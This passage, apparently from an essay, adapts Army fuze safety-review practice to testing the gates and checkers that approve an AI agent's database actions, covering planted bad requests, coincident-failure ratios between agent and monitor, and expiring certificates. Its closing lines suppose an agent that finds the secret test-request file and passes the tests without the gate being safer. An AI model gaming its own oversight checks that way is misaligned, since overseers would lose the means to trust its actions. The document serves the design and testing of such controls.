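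The draft also required what Janow calls "subverted safety testing", such as the rough-handling tests of a fuze with its launch lock missing. The same method works on a gate. In a copy of the system, testers force one condition to pass every time, send bad requests, and repeat this for each condition. Suppose that 1,000 planted requests produce no false permissions with the full gate, 4 without the log check, 90 without the finance team and none without the restore test. The restore test then added nothing against these requests, and the testers need to find out whether it duplicates another condition or whether none of the requests involved a bad backup.

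This method also reduces the number of tests needed to measure dependence. Showing directly that two conditions jointly miss fewer than 1 bad request in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests. If the first is already known to miss 1 in 1,000, testers need only show that the second misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the bad requests that get past the first, which takes 300 tests. Finding 300 such requests is difficult. Testers can create them, for example by stopping the log's recorder, but the result holds only to the extent that the invented failures resemble real ones.

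Testers also put fuzes through several tests in sequence, so that a part weakened by heat then faces vibration. They expose fuzes to harsher conditions than they should ever meet in use. A gate can also fail when several problems occur together, so testers could send it bad requests while its clock is wrong, its log service is restarting and the approver's deputy is on leave.

According to Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, the board prefers a weapon's built-in self-checks only to confirm that circuits are continuous, and it does not support checks that operate the safety features. Testing a live gate with planted requests is also risky, because a request that passes might run. Planted requests should therefore name a dummy database, and the executing account should be able to reach that database but not the real one.

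### Certificates that expire

The board reviews new designs, changes that affect a fuze's safety system, existing fuzes in new uses, and foreign fuzes that the Army wants to adopt. A project needs an interim certificate before initial production and a final one before the fuze reaches soldiers. Each certificate covers one configuration in one application. Janow stresses that the project and the official in charge of it remain responsible even after the board issues a certificate.

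A gate's reviewers need the same independence. The team that builds the agent wants it to finish tasks, and the team that runs the gate hears the complaints about refusals, so both have a reason to be lenient when reviewing the gate. Bunn makes a similar case for having outsiders design guard exercises, since guards are unlikely to look hard for their own slackness.

An agent's configuration changes far more often than a fuze's. A certificate for the database gate would have to name the agent's model and version, any model that checks it, the tools and accounts each can use, the policies, and the kind of action, and it would become invalid if any of these changed. The gate's fixed code may still pass the same tests, but a new model can propose different bad requests, so the old sample no longer represents the requests the gate will receive. Testers also have to remeasure the coincident-failure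 ratio. Ghanem wants each result kept with the decisions it justified.

After each update, the company can run thousands of tests on the automated conditions overnight. It can't test people that way, so it should keep the human conditions stable and avoid retraining approvers with every release. It should also rehearse stopping the agent. Ghanem's list of evidence for effective oversight includes the time people take to halt the system in a drill.

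### Ghanem's protocol and what remains untested

The protocol begins with a probe set, a collection of cases with known flaws and matching cases without any. The system under test produces some of the flaws, and others come from an independent source. For each type of flaw, testers divide the checker's miss rate on the system's own flaws by its miss rate on the independent ones to get the coincident-failure ratio. They repeat the measurement with a checker built on the same model as the system, one from another supplier and one that uses fixed rules.

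In an invented example, a checker misses 12 of 200 bad requests that the agent produced and 4 of 200 that someone else planted. It misses the agent's requests three times as often, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1 to 9, so the result barely distinguishes independence from a serious shared weakness. With 1,000 requests of each kind and the same miss rates, the interval narrows to between 1.8 and 4.9. A good agent may take a long time to produce 1,000 bad requests, and testers who provoke them artificially may get a different kind of mistake.

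Ghanem set out four hypotheses and the result that would refute each, but ran none of the tests. Other researchers have tested parts of these hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a checker built from the same material miss the same security flaws more often than chance | A ratio no different from 1 across types of flaw | Studies of separately generated programs and of models as judges point this way, but none covers building, defending and testing together |
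| Measured overlap predicts joint failure better than the supplier's name | The supplier's name explains most of the variation between pairs | No direct test; in Kim and colleagues' larger comparison, a shared developer added little to agreement on wrong answers |
| People are less independent when they see the machine's verdict first | The order makes no difference | Indirect and mixed, including Cymek's small difference between blind and informed inspectors |
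| With many actions, auditing a sample within set limits catches more errors than approving each one | Approvers catch as many errors as the volume rises | Refusals fell over a session in Anthropic's test, which did not include a comparison with auditing |

The last two can be tested with ordinary office staff and a simulated agent, and a company that plants test requests in its own gate would collect much of the data anyway. It would have to keep those requests secret and replace them regularly, because anyone who learns what they are, including an agent that finds the file, can pass the test without the gate being any safer.
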